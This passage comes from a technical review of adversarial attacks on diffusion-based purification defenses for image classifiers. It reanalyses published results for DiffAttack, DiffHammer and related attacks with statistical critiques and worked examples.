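DiffAttack's published results seem to strongly support its loss. Kang and colleagues used it to attack DiffPure and a 100-step DDPM purifier, and compared it with the strongest earlier attack on each, which was AutoAttack with adjoint gradients for DiffPure and BPDA for the DDPM purifier. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

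| Purifier, dataset and budget | Classifier | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 81.25% | 75.00% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
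| DiffPure, ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 75.00% | 54.69% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 74.22% | 59.38% |

These figures may be imprecise. The paper's nine main results for DiffAttack against DiffPure (the seven above, plus 64.06% and 70.31% under a budget on total length) are all multiples of 1/64, like the results of the $\lambda$ ablation, so they probably also come from 64 images. That would give 46.88% a standard error of six points. The 24-point drop on CIFAR-10 is too large to be sampling error, but each ImageNet drop would be only about two standard errors.

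Kang and colleagues also ran a wider set of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the smaller classifier. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and, like SPSA, needs no gradients from the defense.

| Attack | DiffPure | DDPM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 83.37% | 81.29% |
| Square Attack | 82.81% | 81.68% |
| BPDA | 78.13% | 75.00% |
| Joint attack, purified-image version | 77.83% | 76.26% |
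| Joint attack, score version | 72.74% | not applicable |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% | not applicable |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 54.69% |

None of the other attacks combines the ordinary classification loss with segment-wise backpropagation, so the table doesn't show what the deviated-reconstruction loss contributes.

A transfer test suggests that the adjoint baseline was weak. Kang and colleagues made adversarial images using DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested them on DiffPure with two other classifiers. (The caption says CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the ResNet-50 figures are the ImageNet ones from the first table.) The transferred DiffAttack images left 37.28% accuracy on WideResNet-50-2 and 39.62% on DeiT-S. The adjoint attack left 44.39% and 43.18% when it targeted those classifiers directly. A direct attack on a classifier should lower its accuracy at least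 as much as images made for a different one. The DeiT-S gap is within sampling error, but the WideResNet gap probably isn't.

### Longer diffusion, harder attack

Kang and colleagues also varied the diffusion length on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Noising steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DiffAttack | Ratio |
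|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.88% | 12.46% | 17% |
| 100 | 68.75% | 24.62% | 36% |
| 150 | 67.79% | 28.13% | 41% |
| 200 | 65.62% | 26.83% | 41% |

They conclude that a moderate chain length is best, arguing that short chains make gradients easier to compute and long ones damage the image. The ratio supports the claim about long chains, since the drop between 150 and 200 steps matches the loss of clean accuracy.

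The first half is harder to support, because a shorter diffusion uses fewer network calls but also adds less noise, and so removes less of the perturbation. Holding the noise fixed and denoising in fewer, larger steps would separate the two effects. Running the attack without the deviated-reconstruction loss at each diffusion length would also have helped. If the loss works by shortening the gradient's path, its benefit should grow with the number of steps.

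### Two changes at once

DiffAttack changed both the loss and the gradient computation, and it kept optimizing images that the defense had already misclassified. Its baselines had none of these changes. Lee and Kim got about the same drop without the new loss, using a PGD attack with EOT that left DiffPure at 46.84% robust accuracy, compared with 46.88% under DiffAttack.

The two attacks have a lot in common. Both used a budget of 8/255, a diffusion length of 0.1, 20 random draws per gradient and a single purification for scoring, and Kassis and colleagues list both under WideResNet-28-10. But they also differ in several ways:

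- **Gradients.** Lee and Kim differentiated a shortened surrogate process. Kang and colleagues describe exact gradients through the full one.
- **Optimizer.** Lee and Kim took 200 plain PGD steps. DiffAttack ran 100 iterations in each of two rounds, with momentum and a shrinking step size.
- **Images.** Both papers describe subsets of 512, but not necessarily the same ones. Clean accuracy was 90.07% for Lee and Kim and 89.02% for Kang and colleagues.
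- **Averaging.** Lee and Kim averaged five repetitions, and Kang and colleagues three seeds.

Given these differences, the scores are nearly identical partly by luck. The gap of 0.04 points is smaller than one image in 512, while the standard error of the difference is at least three points. The comparison shows that a drop of this size doesn't require the new loss, but the loss might still have helped in DiffAttack by making up for a worse optimizer.

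Kassis and colleagues state that DiffAttack "continues to use the adjoint method for DiffPure", but they also list it among the attacks that introduced checkpointing, and Kang and colleagues describe segment-wise backpropagation for both kinds of purifier. If DiffAttack did keep adjoint gradients for DiffPure, the gradient method can't explain the fall from 70.64% to 46.88%, and more of the fall would be due to the new loss compensating for bad gradients. Reading DiffAttack's public code should settle the question.

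### The same gradients with and without the loss

*DiffBreak* contains the comparison that the original paper lacked. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented DiffAttack on top of DiffGrad and ran it alongside plain AutoAttack with the same gradients. (Their single-purification score of 48.05% for plain AutoAttack is only three images out of 256 above DiffAttack's published 46.88%, but those two attacks used different numbers of steps and draws.)

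In the controlled test on CIFAR-10, both attacks ran for up to 100 iterations against WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, with 10 draws per gradient and 10 purifications for scoring. On ImageNet, the target was DeiT-S at 4/255, with 16 draws per gradient and 8 purifications for scoring. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Purifier and dataset | Scoring rule | Classifier loss only | With DiffAttack's loss | Change in images |
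|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 39.45% | 39.45% | 0 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Worst case | 17.19% | 15.63% | −4 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 16.80% | 14.45% | −6 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Worst case | 7.03% | 3.91% | −8 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | Majority vote | 32.81% | 42.21% | +24 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | Worst case | 21.09% | 25.00% | +10 |

Better gradients lowered the measured robustness much more than the new loss did. With BPDA, majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.27% for DiffPure and 53.52% for GDMP. Exact gradients with the ordinary loss lowered these figures by 33 and 37 points, respectively. Adding the deviated-reconstruction loss then changed them by 0 and 2.35 points.

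Each percentage has a standard error of up to three points, because the test used 256 images per dataset. If the two columns were independent samples, the majority-vote gap on ImageNet would be 2.2 standard errors and the worst-case gap on GDMP would be 1.6. The other four would be about one or less. (These calculations and the ones that follow are the author's own.)

The columns are probably not independent, because both attacks presumably ran on the same images. Some images are easy for any attack and others are hard for all of them. A paired comparison ignores the images on which the attacks agree and counts how the rest split. The published percentages don't give that split, and it matters a lot. On GDMP under the worst-case rule, the plain attack left 18 images correctly classified and DiffAttack left 10. Two extreme cases are possible:

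- All 10 are among the 18. The added loss then broke eight images that the plain attack couldn't and failed on none that the plain attack broke. A fair coin gives a split as lopsided as 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time.
- None of the 10 are among the 18. The attacks then disagreed on 28 images, splitting 18 to 10, and a coin gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

So the same two percentages could be fairly good evidence that the loss helps, or almost none.

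Comparing the attacks image by image would also give a more precise estimate of the difference on DiffPure, where they tied. If the samples are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the loss's effect on majority-vote accuracy extends about 8.5 points either way. With paired results, it would extend 3.4 points if the attacks disagreed on only 20 images. Even the wider interval falls far short of the 26-point drop that Kang and colleagues reported for DiffPure with the same classifier, although they scored a single purification. Kassis and colleagues could have listed which images each attack broke without any extra compute.

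Kassis and colleagues treat the small worst-case advantages as random variation and the ImageNet result as proof of DiffAttack's "inferiority". This is inconsistent, because 1.6 and 2.2 standard errors aren't very different. They also say that the ImageNet result refutes a possible advantage on GDMP, but they tested DiffAttack on ImageNet only against DiffPure. The data indicate that the loss adds little on CIFAR-10, possibly a few points on GDMP, and that it probably weakened the attack in the one ImageNet configuration they tried.

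The ImageNet result could also be due to the choice of $\lambda$. ImageNet images have roughly fifty times as many values per image as CIFAR-10, so if the distance is summed over pixel values, $\lambda=1$ would make the added loss far stronger on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues don't report testing other values of $\lambda$. A few runs with different values would show whether the loss itself or its weight caused the result.

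The stopping rule may also hide differences between the attacks. Both attacks stop as soon as they succeed, and the defense draws new noise at every iteration. Suppose an image is misclassified after 30% of purifications, always with the same wrong label. In a vote of 10 purifications, that label appears at least six times with a probability of 4.7%, and over 100 independent votes this happens at least once with a probability of 99%. If the vote that stops the attack also determines the final score, the evaluation would almost always count this image as broken, although a fresh vote would usually label it correctly. Both attacks benefit, so the comparison is still fair, but a stronger attack has less room to score higher. Re-scoring each finished image with fresh noise would fix this.

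### DiffAttack against plain PGD

Wang, Fu and colleagues (not the group behind GDMP) had already compared DiffAttack with plain PGD in *DiffHammer* (2024). They ran older attacks as baselines for their own, which selects among random draws. Each baseline had 150 iterations, split over three restarts, and they scored each CIFAR-10 image on 10 purifications. The average accuracy below is the mean over all those purifications.

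| Purifier and setting | PGD, average | DiffAttack, average | PGD, worst case | DiffAttack, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.73% | 57.60% | 31.05% | 33.79% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.41% | 52.83% | 36.91% | 37.70% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 69.80% | 71.52% | 41.02% | 40.04% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 72.32% | 73.52% | 50.00% | 50.78% |
| DiffPure, ImageNette, 4/255 | 54.30% | 53.12% | 46.88% | 46.09% |
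| GDMP, ImageNette, 4/255 | 48.28% | 46.64% | 38.28% | 39.06% |

DiffAttack is slightly better than PGD on average accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. PGD is better on CIFAR-10, and the two are within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

This comparison changes the optimizer along with the loss. DiffAttack here means AutoAttack plus the deviated-reconstruction loss, while the PGD attack uses a fixed step size. The same experiments show how much the optimizer matters on a third defense, LM, which adjusts the image to reduce the denoiser's prediction error. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack against LM without the added loss. Average accuracy at 8/255 was 32.56% under AutoAttack and 17.99% under PGD. A 15-point difference from the optimizer could easily explain why DiffAttack trailed PGD by five points on DiffPure.

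The *DiffBreak* test compares AutoAttack with and without the loss directly, and finds that the loss did not recover most of AutoAttack's deficit to PGD on DiffPure. A comparison across studies might suggest that it did, because AutoAttack trailed PGD by 17 points on DiffPure in Lee and Kim's experiments, while DiffAttack's deficit was five points. However, the two studies used different gradients and classifiers.

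The *DiffHammer* experiments also include the adjoint attack, DiffAttack's original baseline. DiffPure's average accuracy under this attack was 58.61%, one point higher than under DiffAttack. The gap in the original DiffAttack paper was 24 points. The setup may have narrowed it, because Wang and colleagues ran the DiffPure defense with fewer, larger time steps (20 instead of 100), which leaves less room for numerical error to build up in the adjoint method. If DiffAttack's loss mainly repairs gradients over long chains, the shorter chain also left it less error to correct.

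Combining worst-case figures from the two papers gives a rough two-way comparison. DiffHammer's gradient code mixed fine and coarse time steps, and DiffGrad corrects this.

| Gradient code | Loss | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffHammer's | Classifier only (PGD) | 31.05% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer's | With deviated reconstruction (AutoAttack) | 33.79% | 37.70% |
| DiffGrad | Classifier only (AutoAttack) | 17.19% | 7.03% |
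| DiffGrad | With deviated reconstruction (AutoAttack) | 15.63% | 3.91% |

Changing the gradient code lowers accuracy by 14 to 34 points, while changing the loss shifts it by at most about three. The papers used different image subsets and time steps, which may account for some of the larger effect. Kassis and colleagues swap the two PGD figures from *DiffHammer*, giving 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP. This makes DiffAttack look stronger than plain PGD on DiffPure, although Wang and colleagues found it weaker.

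### When could an auxiliary loss still help?

An attacker without exact gradients has the most to gain from a purifier term. The joint attacks of Yoon and colleagues are a useful test because they add this term to an approximate gradient that takes little compute. Three studies compared these attacks with BPDA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Study and purifier | BPDA | Joint, score version | Joint, purified-image version |
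|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, their own purifier | 70.01% | 70.61% | 78.39% |
| Kang and colleagues, DiffPure | 78.13% | 72.74% | 77.83% |
| Wang and colleagues (*DiffHammer*), DiffPure | 70.74% | 77.70% | 64.24% |

The purifier term helped in one version for Kang and colleagues, in the other version for Wang and colleagues, and in neither for Yoon and colleagues. The last row uses accuracy averaged over 10 purifications. In that study, the purified-image version also left lower accuracy than BPDA on GDMP (62.46% versus 80.57%) and on LM (46.88% versus 55.27%). These large drops fit the linear model's prediction for this attack. But the disagreement between studies suggests that implementation details matter as much as the idea, and the optimizers may have differed too. In the same experiments, better gradients lowered accuracy more than the extra term did, with PGD through the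 purifier leaving 52.73% on DiffPure and 49.41% on GDMP.

An auxiliary loss could also help when the attacker can make only a few random draws. In the earlier example of a weak, noisy gradient, 10 draws gave the correct sign 62% of the time and 128 draws 87%. If an auxiliary loss had a nearly noise-free gradient that matched the sign of the true classifier gradient at 70% of such pixel values, it would be right more often than the 10-draw estimate but less often than the 128-draw one. Its advantage over the 10-draw estimate would shrink over a long attack, because its errors repeat at every step instead of averaging out.

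Nobody has measured this agreement for the deviated-reconstruction loss in the experiments above. The *DiffBreak* test used 10 draws on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, few enough that a low-noise gradient should have had a chance to help. But the loss made no difference to the majority vote on DiffPure, which suggests that its gradient is either too noisy or too often wrong. A run with a single draw would be a more favorable test for the loss.

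Finally, the classifier's loss can saturate. For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient at the true class's score is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true label, so the gradient is tiny when the classifier is confidently right. With one random draw, this mostly doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. When gradients are averaged over several draws, the draws on which the attack has already succeeded get the most weight. Suppose three of 10 purifications are misclassified, with $p_y=0.05$, and seven are correct, with $p_y=0.99$. The three failures have a combined weight of $3\times0.95=2.85$, and the seven correct ones have $7\times0.01=0.07$. About 98% of the weight goes to purifications that already give the wrong label, although the attacker needs at least three more misclassifications for a majority.

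The deviated-reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it would still supply a gradient for the other seven. A margin loss would too, because its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. The margin loss also directly measures how close the classifier is to misclassifying the input, which is the attacker's goal. DiffAttack already uses a version of it in its second round, so an attacker who suspects saturation should first try the margin loss without the deviation term.

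## Can an attack single out the purifier's weak random draws?

DiffHammer keeps the ordinary classification loss and changes how the attacker combines gradients from random purifications. EOT averages these gradients with equal weight. Wang and colleagues point out that this works well only if one perturbation can fool most purifications. If different purifications need different perturbations, their gradients may point in opposing directions and cancel, a problem they call the gradient dilemma. DiffHammer tries to find the largest set of purifications that share a weakness and concentrates the attack on those.

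### Two groups that pull apart

A one-dimensional example shows how cancellation could happen. (The example and the calculations based on it are the author's own.) Suppose the attacker controls a single number $r$. Half of all purifications belong to group A and half to group B, with losses

$$L_A(r)=1-(r-2)^2,\qquad L_B(r)=1-(r+2)^2$$

The logistic function $\sigma(L)=1/(1+e^{-L})$ converts a loss $L$ into the probability of a wrong label. Group A is weakest at $r=2$, where its loss is 1 and the probability of a wrong label is 73%. Group B is equally weak at $r=-2$.

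The average of the two losses is $-3-r^2$, so an attacker who maximizes it chooses $r=0$. Both losses are −3 there, and the attack succeeds in about 5% of runs. An attacker who gives up on group B, which is half of the purifications, can choose $r=2$ instead. The attack then succeeds on 73% of group A and practically none of group B. Its overall success rate is 37%, more than seven times the rate at $r=0$.

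This depends on which loss the attacker averages. The loss $L$ used here is the log-odds of a wrong label, which can fall without limit. Moving from $r=0$ to $r=2$ lowers group B's loss from −3 to −15, which pulls the average down sharply even though B's failure rate only drops from 5% to zero. Cross-entropy, as the previous section showed, gives the most weight to purifications that already fail. In this example it equals $\log(1+e^{L})$, with gradient $\sigma(L)\,\nabla L$, so purifications with a very negative $L$ add almost nothing to the gradient. With cross-entropy, $r=0$ is a minimum of the average instead of a maximum, and an attack that starts at $r=0.1$ moves to 2 and reaches the same 37%. Plain EOT with cross-entropy therefore already does some of the selecting that DiffHammer is meant to add.

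### What the theorem compares

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of the two-group claim. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the groups' shares of all purifications, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the perturbations that maximize each group's loss. The theorem assumes that each loss is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $-m_A$ or $-m_B$. Averaging is then less effective than attacking one group alone if

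$$\lVert r_A-r_B\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{8\max\{p_A L_A(r_A),\,p_B L_B(r_B)\}}{\min\{p_A m_A,\,p_B m_B\}}$$

In the example, both second derivatives are −2 and both shares are one half, so the right side is 4. The left side is 16, so the condition holds.

The proof measures effectiveness inconsistently. It shows that the weighted sum $p_AL_A+p_BL_B$ never exceeds the larger of $p_AL_A(r_A)$ and $p_BL_B(r_B)$, but the sum includes both groups and the larger term includes only the targeted one. In the example, the theorem ranks $r=2$ above $r=0$ because it leaves out group B. With both groups included, the sum is lower at $r=2$ (−7) than at $r=0$ (−3), as it must be, because averaging maximizes that sum by definition.

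Leaving it out is reasonable if losing a group does not hurt the attacker, but then the attacks should be compared by success rate, and averaging can have the higher rate even when the condition holds. If the two optima are at $\pm1.05$ instead of $\pm2$, the squared distance between them is 4.41 and the condition still holds, but averaging succeeds in 47% of runs and targeting one group in 38%. In this family of examples, averaging stays ahead until the optima are about 1.24 from zero. The condition is also uninformative when neither group fails more than half the time at its own optimum. Both losses are then negative, so any distance satisfies the inequality, including zero, where the two attacks are identical.

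Strong concavity is also a demanding assumption in 3,072 dimensions, because it requires each group's loss to fall in every direction away from its optimum. If one group's loss depended only on the sky and the other's only on the foreground, an attacker with a per-pixel budget could maximize both at once.

A toy simulation in the same paper is better evidence for the dilemma. It has four clusters of points, and diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. The purifier pulls a point toward the center and then lets it drift back out to a cluster. For points near a diagonal, some random draws produce a horizontal gradient and others a vertical one. Following either gradient alone moves the point toward a cluster of the other class, but following their average moves it across the center to the opposite cluster, which has the same class it started with. Wang and colleagues suggest that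 something similar happens when an attacker tries to turn a cat into a dog, because it's easier to imitate one breed than all of them. They also say that the causes of the dilemma in real purifiers are not fully understood.

### One iteration of DiffHammer

DiffHammer adapts expectation maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden groups, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and optimizing for the estimated groups. By default it uses $N=10$ draws per iteration:

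1. Purify the current image ten times and classify the results. For each purification $i$, store the loss $L_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the purified image. This requires no backpropagation through the purifier.
2. Find a single hypothetical change $\Delta$ to the purified images that would fool as many of them as possible, using a linear estimate of each loss:

$$\Delta^*=\arg\max_\Delta\sum_i\sigma\big(L_i+\Delta^{\top}g_i\big)$$

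3. Give each purification the weight $q_i=\sigma(L_i+\Delta^{*\top}g_i)$, an estimate of the probability that it shares the common weakness.
4. Combine the gradients as $\tilde g=\frac1N\sum_i q_i\,g_i$.
5. Choose one representative purification $j$, the one whose own single-step attack would fool the most others, by maximizing $\sum_i\sigma(L_i+\mathrm{sgn}(g_j)^{\top}g_i)$. Backpropagate $\tilde g$ through this purification only.
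6. Blend the result with the previous iteration's gradient, giving the new one a weight of $1/\sqrt t$ at iteration $t$, and pass it to AutoAttack's update rule.

The formula in step 2 doesn't limit the size of $\Delta$. Ten gradients in 3,072 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so some large enough $\Delta$ raises all ten losses at once. Every weight would then be close to 1, and DiffHammer would reduce to EOT. The attack's selectivity therefore depends on how large the code allows $\Delta$ to be.

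Step 5, gradient grafting, saves time by assuming that the purifier's Jacobian is similar across random draws. It is separate from selection, so an attacker could also use it with equal weights. In an ablation at 8/255, backpropagating through all ten purifications lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.52 points but took about ten times as long. Skipping the purifier's Jacobian raised accuracy by 27.44 points, so even one backward pass through the purifier makes the attack much stronger.

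The ten purifications in step 1 also test the image from the previous iteration. According to the pseudocode, the image's final score is its lowest accuracy over all iterations. Because the purifier draws new noise at every iteration, taking the minimum favors lucky draws, much like the stopping rule that Kassis and colleagues used. If the published scores use this minimum, they overstate every attack's success, especially that of an attack that converges early, because it is tested more times after reaching its best level.

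### Results against other attacks

Wang and colleagues tested three purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives average accuracy over ten purifications, then worst-case accuracy. For DiffPure and GDMP, the AutoAttack column includes DiffAttack's loss.

| Purifier and budget | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 4/255 | 76.27 / 40.82 | 71.52 / 40.04 | 69.80 / 41.02 | 66.62 / 35.16 |
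| GDMP, 4/255 | 80.61 / 52.34 | 73.52 / 50.78 | 72.32 / 50.00 | 68.36 / 47.27 |
| LM, 4/255 | 69.57 / 38.67 | 46.29 / 25.78 | 40.55 / 20.90 | 29.63 / 14.45 |
| DiffPure, 8/255 | 70.74 / 36.72 | 57.60 / 33.79 | 52.73 / 31.05 | 42.54 / 22.66 |
| GDMP, 8/255 | 80.57 / 51.95 | 52.83 / 37.70 | 49.41 / 36.91 | 41.64 / 27.54 |
| LM, 8/255 | 55.27 / 27.54 | 32.56 / 17.97 | 17.99 / 9.38 | 16.15 / 8.01 |

DiffHammer did best in every row. It lowered average accuracy by about 10 points more than PGD on DiffPure at 8/255 and 16 points more on ImageNette at 4/255. It was also fast, reaching 90% of the best attack's effect within 13 to 26 iterations in all of these settings. The worst-case figures need a baseline, though, because even with no attack, DiffPure's worst-case accuracy was only 76.56%, meaning nearly a quarter of the images were misclassified at least once in ten runs.

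The ablation has no row with equal weights, so it's hard to say how much of the lead comes from selecting purifications. Results from two other attacks in the same experiments suggest that much of the gain is possible without selection. DMI randomly transforms the input, and TMI smooths the gradient. Both were designed to make adversarial images transfer between models, and both treat all purifications alike. At 8/255 on DiffPure, DMI left 45.64% average accuracy and TMI left 45.04%, about three points behind DiffHammer and seven or more ahead of PGD. TMI's success fits the linear model from earlier, in which smooth perturbations survive purification. On LM, however, DMI and TMI both did much worse than PGD.

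The advantage also disappeared with classifiers trained on adversarial examples. One such classifier behind DiffPure kept 51.75% to 53.65% average accuracy under the four attacks, and DiffHammer was the weakest attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training shrinking the classifier's gradients, which reduces the conflict between draws. Without a purifier, the same classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy.

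### Do mixed outcomes mean separate groups?

The main evidence that random draws differ in their weaknesses is that the same attacked image can be classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. In the ten runs under attack at 8/255, this happened to 46.3% of images purified by DiffPure. The share was lower for the other two purifiers, with a minimum of 32.6%.

Outcomes can be mixed even when every gradient points the same way. If every purification has the same weakness and the attack has pushed an image to the classifier's decision boundary, the purifier's noise determines which side the image lands on. Averaging the gradients would be the best strategy in that case. Mixed outcomes are also common without an attack. DiffPure's average accuracy on clean images was 90.98%, so at most 9% of them fail every time, but 23% fail at least once, which means at least 14% have mixed outcomes.

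Wang and colleagues also measured the gradients directly. They used the EM procedure to sort each image's gradients into two groups and found that gradients in different groups differ significantly by cosine similarity. But a procedure that sorts vectors by how they respond to a common direction will find some difference in any scattered set of vectors. A control with artificial gradients that share one mean and differ only by random noise would show how much of the difference comes from the sorting itself.

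### Giving the attacker the noise

Another way to measure how much the draws differ is to give the attacker the exact noise values that the purifier will use at test time. The attacker then optimizes the image for that single purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* does this in what it calls the deterministic white-box setting.

The experiment used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. The purifier was a DDPM, which adds noise once at the start and again at each denoising step.

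| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise values (EOT with 10 draws) | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
| The denoising noise | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

An attacker who knows only the initial noise gains little, and the 1.9-point difference is within sampling error. Knowing both sources of randomness lowers robustness by 30 points, more than twice the combined effect of knowing each one separately. Either source can apparently provide much of the protection without the other. DDIM, a deterministic denoiser whose only randomness is the initial noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

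The paper concludes from these accuracies that randomness protects more than purification does, and simple subtraction supports this. The classifier alone had 0% robust accuracy, so purification with known noise adds about 17 points and hiding the noise adds another 30. The 30-point figure is probably too high. With 200 steps and 20 draws, the attacker who did not know the noise reduced accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%, and Kassis and colleagues later used better gradients to get much lower accuracy on DiffPure than this study did. Longer attacks with known noise might reduce the 17 points too.

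*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also plots the loss on a plane through the two attacks' final perturbations, averaged over 128 images. The loss rises steeply toward the known-noise perturbation and only gently toward the EOT one. In the paper's comparison, the loss of adversarially trained classifiers stays fairly flat in all directions. Some of the steepness is expected, since the known-noise attack optimizes for one purification while EOT has to allow for all of them.

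A further test gave the attacker a list of 128 possible noise settings. A single gradient step averaged over all 128 raised the loss much less than a step made for one known setting. The study takes this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw. The test shows that no shared direction is as effective as a tailored one, at least when the attacker takes one step and extends it in a straight line. A full PGD attack on the 128 settings would be a more convincing test.

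These results fit the idea that purifications have different weaknesses, but they don't show that the weaknesses form groups. Each draw's gradient could instead consist of a part shared by all draws and a part unique to that draw. EOT keeps the shared part and averages out the rest. If the shared part made up a tenth of the gradient's squared length, a step along it would raise the loss on any one draw about 32% as much as a step of the same length along that draw's own gradient. The known-noise attack would then be far stronger than EOT, but DiffHammer would have no group to target, because it needs a gradient component that many draws share and others lack.

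Averaging over more random draws strengthens the attack, which suggests that the directions useful against different draws have a substantial part in common. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* increased the number of draws per attack step from one to ten, robust accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points on all four purifiers tested. More draws also brought the attack direction closer to the one computed with the noise known, though each additional draw helped less. If the useful directions mostly canceled, a more precise average would not have helped the attack this much.

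### Selection with exact gradients

Kassis and colleagues object to DiffHammer for much the same reason as they object to DiffAttack's loss. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients already steers the purifier and can turn a resistant purification into a vulnerable one. They conclude that the division between resistant and vulnerable purifications isn't fixed, and that using it to guide an attack can only mislead the attacker.

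The first part is right, but their theorem doesn't support the conclusion. The theorem shows that averaging gradients over random purifications gives the gradient of the expected loss. This is true of any smooth random defense, including the two-group example, where the attack can still settle at $r=0$ even though the average gradient is exact. DiffHammer also doesn't keep its groups fixed in practice, since it draws new purifications and computes new weights at every iteration.

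In a more informative experiment, they ran DiffHammer and plain AutoAttack with the same exact gradients, as part of the CIFAR-10 test that also covered DiffAttack's loss.

| Purifier | Scoring rule | Plain attack | DiffHammer | Change in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Majority vote | 39.45% | 38.28% | −3 |
| DiffPure | Worst case | 17.19% | 10.16% | −18 |
| GDMP | Majority vote | 16.80% | 25.39% | +22 |
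| GDMP | Worst case | 7.03% | 7.81% | +2 |

Correct gradients again mattered more than the attack strategy. They lowered DiffHammer's worst-case figures from 22.66% to 10.16% on DiffPure and from 27.54% to 7.81% on GDMP. Even the plain attack with exact gradients did better than the original DiffHammer on both purifiers.

Kassis and colleagues count the GDMP majority-vote gap as a real failure of DiffHammer but dismiss the worst-case differences, as they do for DiffAttack. If the samples are treated as independent, the 18-image gap on DiffPure is 2.3 standard errors and the 22-image gap on GDMP is 2.4, so the two gaps are about equally strong evidence.

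The two gaps are compatible because different attacks work best under the two scoring rules. Under the worst-case rule, one error is enough, so an attacker benefits from concentrating on the draws that are easiest to fool. Under majority vote, a weakness shared by fewer than half of the purifications helps little, so the attacker has to work on the harder ones. In the example with optima at $\pm1.05$, both strategies almost always cause at least one error in ten purifications. Averaging causes at least six errors in 32% of cases, while targeting one group does so in 14%.

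On both purifiers, DiffHammer did better relative to the plain attack under the worst-case rule than under majority vote, as this reasoning predicts. Selection may not be the only cause, because GDMP purifies the image four times and its Jacobian may therefore vary more between draws. That would increase the error from sending all the gradients back through one representative. Running DiffHammer's weights with full backpropagation would separate the two explanations.

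An attack does best on average accuracy by fooling the most purifications in total, regardless of which images they come from. DiffHammer's lead over PGD on DiffPure was largest under this measure, but Kassis and colleagues don't report it. They argue that a few fragile images can dominate the average, although with 256 images each one contributes at most 0.4 points. Without the average accuracy, we can't tell how much of DiffHammer's original 10-point lead remains once both attacks have correct gradients.

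## What happens when the attack maximizes the denoiser's own error?

DiffAttack and DiffHammer both need a classifier. The most direct purifier-targeted objective leaves it out and changes the image to raise the score network's own training loss:

$$L_{\text{den}}(x_a)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

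At each PGD step, the attacker draws a random noise level $t$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ and calls the network only once, so the attack needs little memory.

The loss comes from work on protecting images, such as paintings that artists post online, from being edited or having their style copied with models like Stable Diffusion. AdvDM, a method from 2023, adds a small perturbation to the image that maximizes the denoising error, so that edits and imitations come out distorted. Because the aim is to spoil the generated picture rather than to cause a wrong label, these results don't translate directly into robust accuracy.

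Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so its denoiser works on an encoder's code instead of pixels, and AdvDM backpropagates through both networks. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) describes several variants. PhotoGuard's encoder attack doesn't use the denoiser and instead moves the image's code toward a target image's code, as the latent attack on autoencoders does. Mist adds AdvDM's loss to PhotoGuard's. SDS saves time by leaving the denoiser's Jacobian out of AdvDM's gradient.

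### A large error can mean the denoiser worked

Substituting the definition of $x_t$ into the earlier formula for the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean image gives an exact identity, which holds for any network. (The derivation and the calculations in this section are the author's own.)

$$\lVert \hat x_0-x_a\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

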